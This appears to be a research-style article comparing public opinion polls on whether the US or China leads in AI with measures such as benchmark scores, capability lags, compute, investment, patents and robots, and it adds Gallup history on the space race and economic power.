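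For now, Pew's result deserves more weight than Public First's. Pew recruited its respondents at random and published its exact question, while Public First's question is known only from news reports. But Rasmussen found a tie using almost the same answer choices as Pew, which is a good reason not to treat Pew's three-to-one ratio as settled.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A pollster could separate these explanations with a split-sample experiment, which gives randomly chosen parts of one sample different versions of a survey. Half the respondents would get Pew's wording and half would get Public First's, with the same answer choices for everyone. In each group, a random half would compare the two countries' economies and armed forces before the question on AI, and the rest would start with the AI question. The pollster would run the experiment on both a probability-based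 panel and an opt-in panel, weighting both by the same traits.

This makes eight groups. With the equivalent of 500 unweighted respondents in each, or 4,000 in all, every comparison would use the full sample: 2,000 people with one wording against 2,000 with the other, and likewise for the earlier questions and the type of panel. For a share near 30%, the margin of error on such a difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/2,000) ≈ 0.028,

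or 2.8 points. The experiment would easily detect a cause that accounted for even a third of the 39-point difference.

If Public First's wording put the United States ahead on both panels, the wording would be responsible. If both wordings put China ahead on the probability-based panel and the United States ahead on the opt-in panel, the cause would be who joins each panel. A US lead that appeared only after the questions on the economy and the military would point to question order. The causes could also reinforce each other, for example if "innovation" helped the United States only among opt-in respondents. That would be harder to detect because it requires comparing two differences, each between groups of 1,000, which doubles the margin of error to 5.7 points.

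Testing the wording alone would be much cheaper. A pollster could split 2,000 people from a single panel evenly between the two versions, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points.

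## What people in other countries say

The Public First poll that put the United States ahead among Americans also covered 14 other countries. Majorities in Japan, India and Vietnam considered the United States the dominant power in AI, but respondents in the other 11 countries saw China as the leader, as Dahlkamp reported in *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026). GZERO Media (2026) names all 15 countries, so the 11 must be Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Poland, Singapore and South Africa. Public First did not poll in China.

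Headlines about what "the world" thinks are based on the number of countries rather than people, and India alone has more inhabitants than those 11 countries combined. But Public First probably interviewed people online, which in India or Nigeria leaves out much of the population, so these results are a poor basis for estimating what share of humanity holds a view.

### Majorities or pluralities

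Press accounts differ on the size of China's lead. The Next Web writes that "a clear majority" in each of the 11 countries put China ahead. The published figures don't support this. Chen gives China's share in Canada, Britain and France as "at least 40 per cent", which suggests that not all three results were above 50%. Dahlkamp reports "majorities" in Japan, India and Vietnam, but says only that people in the other 11 countries "see China as the leader".

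Where only 40% of respondents named China, its lead may have been small. If a quarter answered "don't know", as in the American sample, 35% would have named the United States. With about 1,200 respondents, the margin of error on that 5-point gap would be about 5 points.

A majority is more plausible in Germany, where only 23% named the United States, the lowest share in any of the 15 countries. If fewer than 27% of Germans answered "don't know", more than half must have named China. Some of the other countries may have had majorities too, but the evidence supports only "plurality" for the 11 as a group.

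### Who will build superintelligence

In a February poll by Public First, pluralities in four of the same countries (Canada, Germany, France and the United Kingdom) thought China was more likely than the United States to develop the first superintelligent AI, according to Politico. Superintelligent AI usually means a system that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. At least 2,000 people responded in each country, giving a margin of error of about 2 points.

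This result doesn't directly confirm the one from June, because someone could think the United States is ahead today and still expect China to reach superintelligence first. But it does make it less likely that the June result was a fluke of one sample or one wording.

Many respondents may have been judging Chinese technology in general. Politico points out that China leads Western countries in batteries and robotics, and that Chinese designs have become the global standard in electric cars and solar panels. Most people can judge a car more easily than they can compare two AI models.

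### Trust in the models

People who thought China had the most capable AI did not necessarily trust it. Public First calculated a net trust score for each country's AI models: the share of people who trusted them minus the share who distrusted them. Chen reports a score of +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China, which came tenth.

Japan's first place suggests that these scores measure something other than capability. Probably few people outside Japan have used a Japanese model, so most were presumably relying on their opinion of Japan or its products.

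A net score also doesn't show how many people have no opinion. The Next Web reports that 19% of non-Americans distrusted American models. If the +16 is roughly right for non-Americans too, about 35% of them trusted American models and nearly half took neither side. The Next Web describes both strong trust and strong distrust of Chinese models, which suggests that China's −8 reflects more than a few people on each side.

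The comparison is slightly unfair to China, because people trusted models from their own country most and the poll included Americans and Japanese but no Chinese. But this can't explain much of the gap. If Public First had added a Chinese sample as large as each of the others, and everyone in it had trusted Chinese models, China's average would have risen only from −8 to about −1.

Most of those who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway, according to The Next Web, even though more than three-quarters of all respondents thought it important to keep their data in their own country. The number of people who use a country's AI is therefore a poor guide to how many trust it.

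### Trust to regulate AI

Trusting a government to regulate AI is different from trusting the models its companies make. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents a Pew survey that covered trust in governments to regulate AI, along with jobs and inequality. Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026.

In Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem, people trusted China more than either the United States or the European Union to regulate AI, as The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports. Across the seven middle-income countries where Pew asked about this, the median was 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. (The median is the middle country's result, so a small country counts as much as a large one.)

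These results cover 12 countries and regions, not all 37 countries. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, mentions this limit only in its summary, not in its headline. Pew had asked about the same three powers in 25 countries a year earlier, so the 12 may be the places it added in 2026 to reach 37.

The earlier results were much worse for China. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that, across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, while 60% said they did not trust China. The difference between that 27% and the later 43% does not show that trust in China jumped within a year, because the first figure covers 25 countries, many of them wealthy, and the second covers seven middle-income ones.

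The EU's lead in 2025 also shows that trust differs from capability, since the best-known AI companies are American and Chinese. European loyalty does not fully explain the lead, because the median for the EU was 48% even in the non-member countries, well above the American figure. In the nine member countries it was 54%.

### Whether the answers follow general opinion of the two countries

People may answer questions about AI partly according to how they feel about China and the United States, and those feelings have changed quickly. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports on Pew interviews with 42,151 people in 36 countries from February 8 to May 13, 2026. In the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favorable view of the United States fell from 58% to 36%, while the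 median share with a favorable view of China rose from 32% to 46%.

In 25 of the 36 countries and territories surveyed, more people now view China favorably than view the United States favorably, according to Michigan Public's *China and Xi favored over U.S. and Trump in many nations* (2026). Six prefer the United States, and five are about evenly divided.

Pew found in 2025 that people's trust in each power to regulate AI varied with how favorably they viewed it. The four countries Pew singled out that year for trusting China more than the United States were Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria, according to The National (2025), and all four also had a better opinion of China. Moira Fagan, one of the researchers behind the 2026 survey, has pointed to improving views of China in many middle-income countries, The News International reports.

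No one seems to have published a similar analysis of which country people think is ahead, but Public First's poll can be compared with Pew's favorability survey. Thirteen countries besides the United States were in both. The table lists those most favorable to China first.

| Country | Favorable view of US | Favorable view of China | China's lead (points) | Seen as ahead in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
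| Indonesia | 29% | 72% | +43 | China |
| Singapore | 34% | 73% | +39 | China |
| Mexico | 40% | 59% | +19 | China |
| South Africa | 35% | 52% | +17 | China |
| Nigeria | 63% | 78% | +15 | China |
| Canada | 33% | 44% | +11 | China |
| France | 27% | 36% | +9 | China |
| Germany | 27% | 33% | +6 | China |
| Britain | 41% | 46% | +5 | China |
| Brazil | 47% | 46% | −1 | China |
| Poland | 49% | 39% | −10 | China |
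| India | 45% | 23% | −22 | US |
| Japan | 50% | 11% | −39 | US |

Japan best fits the idea that people see the country they prefer as the leader in AI. Only 11% of Japanese adults have a favorable view of China, the lowest share in any of the 36 countries, and a majority of Public First's Japanese respondents put the United States ahead in AI. Poland doesn't fit, because Poles prefer the United States by 10 points but Poland was among the countries that put China ahead.

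Overall, the answers on AI closely match general opinion. The two countries that named the United States as the leader in AI are also the two that prefer it most strongly. If general opinion were unrelated to the answers on AI, the chance of this would be 1 in 78, because there are 78 ways to pick two countries out of 13.

The match does not prove that liking a country makes people think it is ahead. Admiration for Chinese technology could also improve people's opinion of China, or both could depend on something else, such as a conflict with China. India, Japan and Vietnam have territorial disputes with China, and people there may be reluctant to credit a rival. (Pew's favorability survey did not include Vietnam.) South Korea, the Philippines and Israel would be useful comparisons because people there also prefer the United States, but Public First did not poll in those countries.

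People don't have to like China to think it is ahead in AI. Only a third of Germans view it favorably, yet they were the least likely of all 15 publics to name the United States. Pew Research Center found that views of China tend to be more negative in wealthier countries, with Singapore an exception. Yet in Public First's poll, six of the seven advanced economies other than the United States put China ahead, compared with five of the seven emerging ones. If the answers depended on a good opinion of China, the wealthier countries should have been less likely to put it ahead.

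A bad opinion of the United States may matter more, at least among its allies. Of the countries in the table, Germany and France have the lowest shares of people with a favorable view of the United States. In the POLITICO Poll, majorities in Canada and Germany agreed that any moves closer to China were happening because the United States had become harder to depend on, rather than because China had become more reliable. Some respondents may have rated the United States lower on AI for the same reason. But opinion of the United States cannot fully explain the answers, because Nigerians have the most favorable view of it in the table and still put China ahead.

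Trust in AI models follows people's general opinion of the two countries least of all. China is more popular than the United States in most of the 13 countries, but Public First's respondents overall trusted American models much more than Chinese ones. This may be because people use chatbots for private matters and worry about what a government could do with their data. Schulman and colleagues found that a median of 39% across the 36 countries thought the US government respected its people's personal freedoms, compared with 26% for China's. This was one of the few subjects on which the United States still did better than China, although its advantage had been shrinking.

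## Which country leads on measures of the technology

American companies had the strongest AI models in June 2026, when Pew asked its question, and still do in December. The United States also leads in computing power and private investment, while China leads in open-weight models, research papers, patents and industrial robots.

Some of these measures are more relevant to Pew's question than others. Pew asked about "developing" AI, and models are the most direct product of that work. Computing power and money are inputs, which matter more for who will be ahead in a few years. Papers and patents vary widely in quality. Robot counts mainly measure how far a country has automated its factories, and many industrial robots just repeat programmed movements.

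### The best models in June 2026

The most useful test from around the time of the interviews is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, six days before Pew began interviewing. CAISI considered it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time, and found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. That put Z.ai about six months behind OpenAI.

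The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in percent. Each row is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are Chinese, and the other three models are American.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
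| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (turning browser flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The Chinese models were roughly level with the American ones in mathematics and science but far behind on PortBench. PortBench is the hardest of these tests to prepare for, because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private. The questions in public benchmarks circulate online, so a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident.

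This may be why Chinese developers have rated their own models higher than CAISI did. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI (2026) had found a similar difference when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models from two months earlier, but CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

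CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American companies to be ahead, so its results call for some caution. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Researchers outside the government have also found that Chinese models lag American ones by several months.

### How to compute a lag in months

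Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI found that American models always held the highest score from 2023 to the end of 2025. The best Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 months. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) says China was once up to five years behind, which is far longer than any lag Epoch AI measured in this period.

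Epoch computes the lag for each day. It takes the score of the best Chinese model on that day and finds the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time between the two days.

For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6 in a later data set from Epoch AI. The best American models scored about 150 from August to mid-November 2025. On November 18, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, more than one point above Kimi K2.6. The last day without a better American model was therefore November 17, 154 days, or about five months, before Kimi K2.6 was released.

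The same scores give a longer lag if it is counted from the American model's release. Kimi K2.6 had matched GPT-5, which came out on August 7, 2025, so the lag becomes more than eight months. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5 also counts from the American model's release.

A third approach is to divide the gap in scores by the speed of progress. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. On April 20 the best American score was 157.7, or 6.1 points above Kimi K2.6. The lag is then

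6.1 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 5.2 months.

Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. That release alone widened the gap to almost 8 points and lengthened the lag to 6.6 months.

Two reports can therefore describe the same models even if one gives a lag of five months and the other eight. With Epoch's day-by-day method, the lag also grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Without one, a five-month lag in April would have become seven months by mid-June.

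The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To allow for this uncertainty when comparing open-weight and closed models for January through May 2026, Epoch counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was clearly better. Open models lagged by an average of four months on this measure, and by six when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score. This is roughly a comparison between China and the United States, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

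These results suggest that China was four to eight months behind the United States in June 2026, and CAISI's six months is a reasonable single estimate. The true lag could be longer, because American companies don't always release their best models, and Epoch can only score models with enough public results.

### Why a gap of 3% and a lag of six months can both be true

Many news reports in spring 2026 said that China had almost closed the gap with the United States, based on Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics. As The Next Web (2026) reported, the AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points on Arena, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464.

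Arena is a website where people read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its scores come from those votes, and only the difference between two scores has a meaning. With a lead of 39 points, the American model should win a share of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56,

or 56% of the votes. The 2.7% has no such meaning. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the American model would still win 56% of the votes, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%.

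Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones on Arena. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). A model with a 300-point lead is expected to win 85% of the votes against its rival. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model.

Many of the questions people ask on Arena are probably easy for both models, and easy questions hide differences in ability. CAISI uses a statistical method that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When a task is easy for two models, both probabilities are close to 1, even if one model has much higher ability. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving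 a task by 10.

On that scale GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, and it succeeds 93% of the time. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves an easier task 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds 99.6% of the time. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 43 percentage points on the harder task and less than 5 on the easier one. The real scores show a similar pattern, with the two models 3 points apart on OTIS-AIME and 34 points apart on PortBench.

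Percentages of Epoch's index can also mislead. The average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points, which is only about 5% of the leading score but takes almost seven months to make up at 14 points a year.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 6% in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The lead had been 9% in May and had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. These figures can't be converted into months either, but CAISI also found a shrinking American lead, from eight months over DeepSeek V4 in April to six over GLM-5.2 in June. Chinese models were still behind but catching up when Pew interviewed people.

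### Kimi K3 in July

The strongest evidence for ranking China level with the United States was the performance of the Chinese model Kimi K3. K3 scored 1,679 in a ranking by Arena's users of how well models program the visible part of websites, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 (1,631) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (1,618). According to the AI news site The Decoder, it was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking.

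That headline was exaggerated. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved nearly 90%.

K3 was also well behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. K3 completed 17 of them on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, K3 never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious result. The best models did so 20 times on average. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests, however, so Chinese models had improved within a month.

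The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says distillation may explain the weak hacking results. This is plausible because American companies try to stop their models from helping with attacks, so a developer distilling those models would get few useful answers about hacking. The article also cites an estimate by the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025.

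Estimates of K3's overall lag depend on how heavily its weak subjects are weighted. In *Kimi K3* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 57 points on a general index and called it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had come out on April 23, less than three months before K3. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use and put the lag at four months at least, and more likely six.

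According to NDTV, Alibaba claimed that another Chinese model, Qwen3.8 Max Preview, was second only to Fable 5. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, compared with their developers' claims, are a reason to wait for outside tests before believing Alibaba's claim.

### The models of autumn 2026

On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50 points, and the highest-scoring Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46.

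Other Chinese models scored much lower. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (Yang, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 32 points each. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small and cheap model, scored 36.

The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader was 3 points on the old version of the Artificial Analysis index and 12 on the new one. Most of that increase probably reflects changes to the tests rather than Chinese developers falling back. Tests with private questions or unpublished answers now make up 60% of the index, and long practical tasks count for more than before.

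Some models may have done worse on the new tests because they had learned the old public questions too well. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and CAISI's PortBench results are consistent with this. The new tasks may also suit American models better. Still, the 12-point gap is probably the more realistic of the two, because companies buy AI for long practical tasks and private questions are harder to train on.

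Chinese models did well on one of the new private tests. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, grades whether the people who maintain a piece of software would accept a model's changes to it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, slightly more than Gemini 4 Argon's 25.7%. But in November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its new Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

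Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also led the general index on November 18, when Google's Gemini 4 Neon took third place, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). American companies thus held the top three places going into December.

Percentage gaps between the two countries are of little use unless the reader knows which test they come from. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3% on October 9, the lowest on record. Less than three weeks later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 12 points below the leader's 58, a gap of 21%.

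Commentators disagree about what will happen next. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months because of pressures including export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, stressed that the United States relies on three leading companies while China has dozens of strong ones. Several Chinese companies have taken turns producing the country's best model in 2026, which makes China less dependent on any one of them, but they are still close behind the American leaders.

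The United States also leads in the number of "notable" models, with 50 to China's 30 in the AI Index's latest count, according to Caixin Global (2026).

### Computing power and chips

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of computing operations, and American companies can run far more of them. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is about 33 times its estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025 (1.5 × 10²⁵), and about 86 times its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026 (5.8 × 10²⁴). Epoch labels the estimates for Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max "speculative", but even a large error would leave Grok 4 well ahead.

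More computing power does not guarantee a better model. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, while Grok 4, which used much more computing power, scored 147.4. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, had six more months to learn from others' work, and distillation may have helped, but the result is still impressive. Such efficiency helps explain how Chinese companies stay within months of the frontier despite the export controls.

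Chinese AI companies are nonetheless short of chips. In written testimony for a congressional hearing in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that export controls and a lack of capital were limiting their access to computing power, which was holding them back, particularly start-ups. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specializes in Chinese technology, told Egypt Independent that AI developers "can't get the volume" they need from domestic suppliers, since American restrictions also make it hard for those suppliers to expand production.

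President Trump has approved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, which is two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. When Egypt Independent reported this, Beijing had not yet officially allowed the imports. The Chinese government needs the chips now, but buying them from Nvidia would take business away from the domestic chip industry it wants to grow.

The AI Index puts China ahead in energy infrastructure, and the White House complained in its AI Action Plan that America's power supply is stagnant. This advantage in electricity will matter more if China can get chips more easily. For now, the United States is clearly ahead in usable computing power.

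### Private investment

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into AI in China, according to the AI Index figures that The Next Web reported.

Comparing only private investment makes China look weaker than it is. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* points out that this leaves out Chinese state funds, which also invest in AI. To close the gap, though, those funds would have had to invest about $273 billion more in a year than the American government did. The private investment figures also leave out what large companies such as Google and Alibaba spend on AI from their own revenue.

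Investment measures confidence and resources rather than results. Z.ai, for example, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, but produced a model just six months behind OpenAI's.

### Open-weight models and prices

China has the best open-weight models. It took the lead in developing them during 2025, according to a Stanford analysis reported by The Decoder. GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in June 2026. In late October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 had the highest index scores among models already available to download, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was due to join them within days.

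American companies have also released open-weight models, but weaker ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, compared with 151.6 for Kimi K2.6. That gap of about 11 points is larger than the gap between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5.

China's lead here is partly due to business strategy. The leading American companies could release far stronger open-weight models now, but they prefer to sell access. Chinese companies have loosened their licenses over time, and most now place almost no limits on use or modification. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper for Congress from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that this strategy reinforces China's industrial dominance. If that is right, open models could help China in manufacturing even while its best models still trail America's.

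Many Chinese models are also cheap. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both solved. The DeepSeek model cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported in August that Chinese companies were winning more and more business worldwide because of their low prices, although the top American models remained more capable.

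AI companies charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so a model with a lower rate can still cost more to use if it writes much more while working on a task. Axios reported that K3's price was 40% lower than Opus 4.8's, but Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost more on its test of office work, where K3 took nearly an hour per task.

### Papers and patents

China files 69.7% of the world's AI patents and publishes 23.2% of its AI research papers, the largest share of each, according to The Next Web's report on the AI Index. China also published 812 papers on responsible AI in 2025, compared with 394 from the United States, according to CIW. The United States led in that field a year earlier.

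Patent counts don't measure how influential the patents are. Citations are a rough guide to influence, because inventors and patent examiners cite the earlier patents that a new one builds on. CIW reports that American patents receive more than half of all citations to AI patents, even though China files more than two-thirds of the patents. By this measure, the average American AI patent is far more influential than the average Chinese one.

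The difference in quality is probably smaller for papers. Caixin Global puts China's share of the most cited AI papers at 41%, well above its share of all papers. The United States could still have a larger share, so the figure shows only that China publishes a good deal of influential research as well as a large amount overall.

The supply of researchers is also moving in China's favor. The AI Index found that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States had dropped by 89% since 2017. American companies have long relied on researchers from abroad, so a lasting decline could weaken them, though they still lead in models.

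### Industrial robots

China's lead is clearest in industrial robots. Its factories installed 54% of the world's new ones in 2024, according to CIW, and about nine times as many as American factories. Part of the difference is that China has more manufacturing to automate.

The figure matters for AI because factories can use better models to control robots, and China will have more robots to control. But it only measures how widely a country uses robots. A country that bought all its robots abroad and did no AI research could still do well on this measure.

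### The measures compared

The table shows which country leads on each measure. The newest figures for investment, papers, patents and robots cover full years before 2026, so they are the best available for both June and December.

| Measure | Leader in June 2026 | Leader in December 2026 | Size of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models overall | US | US | About six months in June (CAISI); 12 points, 58 to 46, in late October (Artificial Analysis) |
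| Number of notable models | US | US | 50 to 30 (Caixin Global) |
| Computing power | US | US | Grok 4 took about 33 times as many operations to train as Qwen3-Max (Epoch AI, rough estimates) |
| Private investment | US | US | $285.9 billion to $12.4 billion (The Next Web) |
| Influence of patents | US | US | More than half of all citations (CIW) |
| Open-weight models | China | China | About 11 points between Kimi K2.6 and gpt-oss-120b in spring 2026 (Epoch AI) |
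| Number of patents | China | China | 69.7% of the world total (The Next Web) |
| Number of research papers | China | China | 23.2% of the world total (The Next Web) |
| New industrial robots | China | China | 54% of the world total, about nine times the US number (CIW, The Next Web) |

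## Why many Americans name China

American companies had the strongest AI models in June 2026, but Americans named China as the leader three times as often as they named the United States. Americans' beliefs about which country is ahead have differed from the usual measures before, in Gallup polls about the space race and economic power.

### Space in the 1960s

In 1961, when Gallup first asked whether the United States or Russia was ahead in space, 38% of Americans named each country and 24% were unsure. In late June 1965, 47% named the United States and 24% named Russia. Another 26% had no opinion, not far below the 33% who were unsure about AI in Pew's survey.

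The Soviet cosmonaut Alexei Leonov made the world's first spacewalk on March 18, 1965. Edward White made the first American one on June 3, three weeks before that year's poll. Many Americans put their country ahead when it had only just matched a Soviet feat. NASA has since written that it was "quickly catching up" at the time, which implies that it was still behind.

White's spacewalk may have changed people's minds, but the two polls are four years apart, and opinion could have shifted at any time between them.

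### The leading economic power

Since 2000, Gallup has asked which is the world's leading economic power, offering the United States, China, Japan, Russia, India and the European Union in rotating order. The obvious measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, but economists convert Chinese GDP into dollars either at market exchange rates or by purchasing power, which corrects for differences in prices. If a haircut costs $20 in Ohio and the equivalent of $5 in Henan, the Chinese haircut counts for a quarter as much as the American one at market exchange rates, but for the same amount by purchasing power. Because many things are cheaper in China, its economy looks larger when measured by purchasing power.

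Gallup (2021) published the results up to 2021. The 2023 figures are the latest on Gallup's page of long-term trends. The last two columns show which economy was larger by each method.

| Survey | Named China | Named the US | Larger at exchange rates | Larger at purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | 10% | 65% | US | US |
| February 2008 | 40% | 33% | US | US |
| February 2009 | 39% | 37% | US | US |
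| February 2011 | 52% | 32% | US | US |
| February 2012 | 53% | 33% | US | US |
| February 2013 | 53% | 32% | US | US |
| February 2014 | 52% | 31% | US | About equal |
| February 2016 | 50% | 37% | US | About equal |
| February 2018 | 44% | 42% | US | China |
| February 2020 | 39% | 50% | US | China |
| February 2021 | 50% | 37% | US | China |
| February 2023 | 42% | 44% | US | China |

Measured at exchange rates, the American economy was larger than China's every time Gallup asked. China's was roughly a tenth as large in 1999, half as large in 2011 and 70% as large in 2020. Yet more Americans named China than the United States in nine of the twelve surveys, although China's leads in 2009 and 2018 were small enough to be due to chance.

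Purchasing power does not explain the answers either. Measured that way, China's economy passed that of the United States between 2014 and 2017, depending on the price data. But majorities of Americans already named China in 2011, 2012 and 2013, when its economy was still smaller by both methods. In 2020, when China's economy was larger by purchasing power, half of Americans named the United States.

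The sharpest change came between February 2020 and February 2021, when an 11-point American lead became a 13-point Chinese lead. The relative size of the two economies hardly changed during that time.

Gallup thinks people's answers depend partly on how the American economy is doing. Americans named the United States most often in 2000, during the dot-com boom, and in February 2020, when Gallup found economic confidence at its highest in two decades. By February 2021 the pandemic had damaged the economy, and more Americans again named China than the United States. The 2023 result fits this explanation less well, because Americans were unhappy with their economy but named the United States more often than in 2021. Gallup's Jeff Jones suggested that people had also heard about China's economic troubles (Semafor, *More Americans believe the U.S. is beating China economically, Gallup finds*,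 2023).

Americans' opinion of China seems to have little effect on whether they name it as the leader. Gallup's trend page shows that the share of Americans with a favorable view of China fell from 53% in 2018 to 15% in 2023, while the share naming it as the leading economic power fell only from 44% to 42%. Countries that like China more also tend to see it as ahead in AI, but Americans' view of China's economic strength has not followed their opinion of the country.

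### How the parties changed their answers

Republicans changed their views earlier than Democrats. Jones told Semafor that Republicans were very positive about American economic power while Trump was in office and became more negative as soon as he left. Between 2021 and 2023, the share naming the United States rose by 14 points among Democrats and 9 points among independents, according to Gallup's *More Americans See U.S. as Leading Economic Power*. Republicans' views hardly changed in those two years, and they still named China over the United States, 48% to 43%.

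The same thing happened under earlier presidents. Gallup's *In U.S., Majority Still Names China as Top Economic Power* (2013) reports that in 2008, under George W. Bush, 50% of Republicans but only 26% of Democrats named the United States as the top economic power. After two years of Barack Obama's presidency, Republicans switched to China.

The change of president cannot fully explain the drop in 2021, though. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans and US-China Trade Relations* (2021), between 2019 and 2021 the share who considered the American economy stronger than China's fell from 44% to 31% among Republicans, and also from 36% to 30% among Democrats, whose party had just won the White House.

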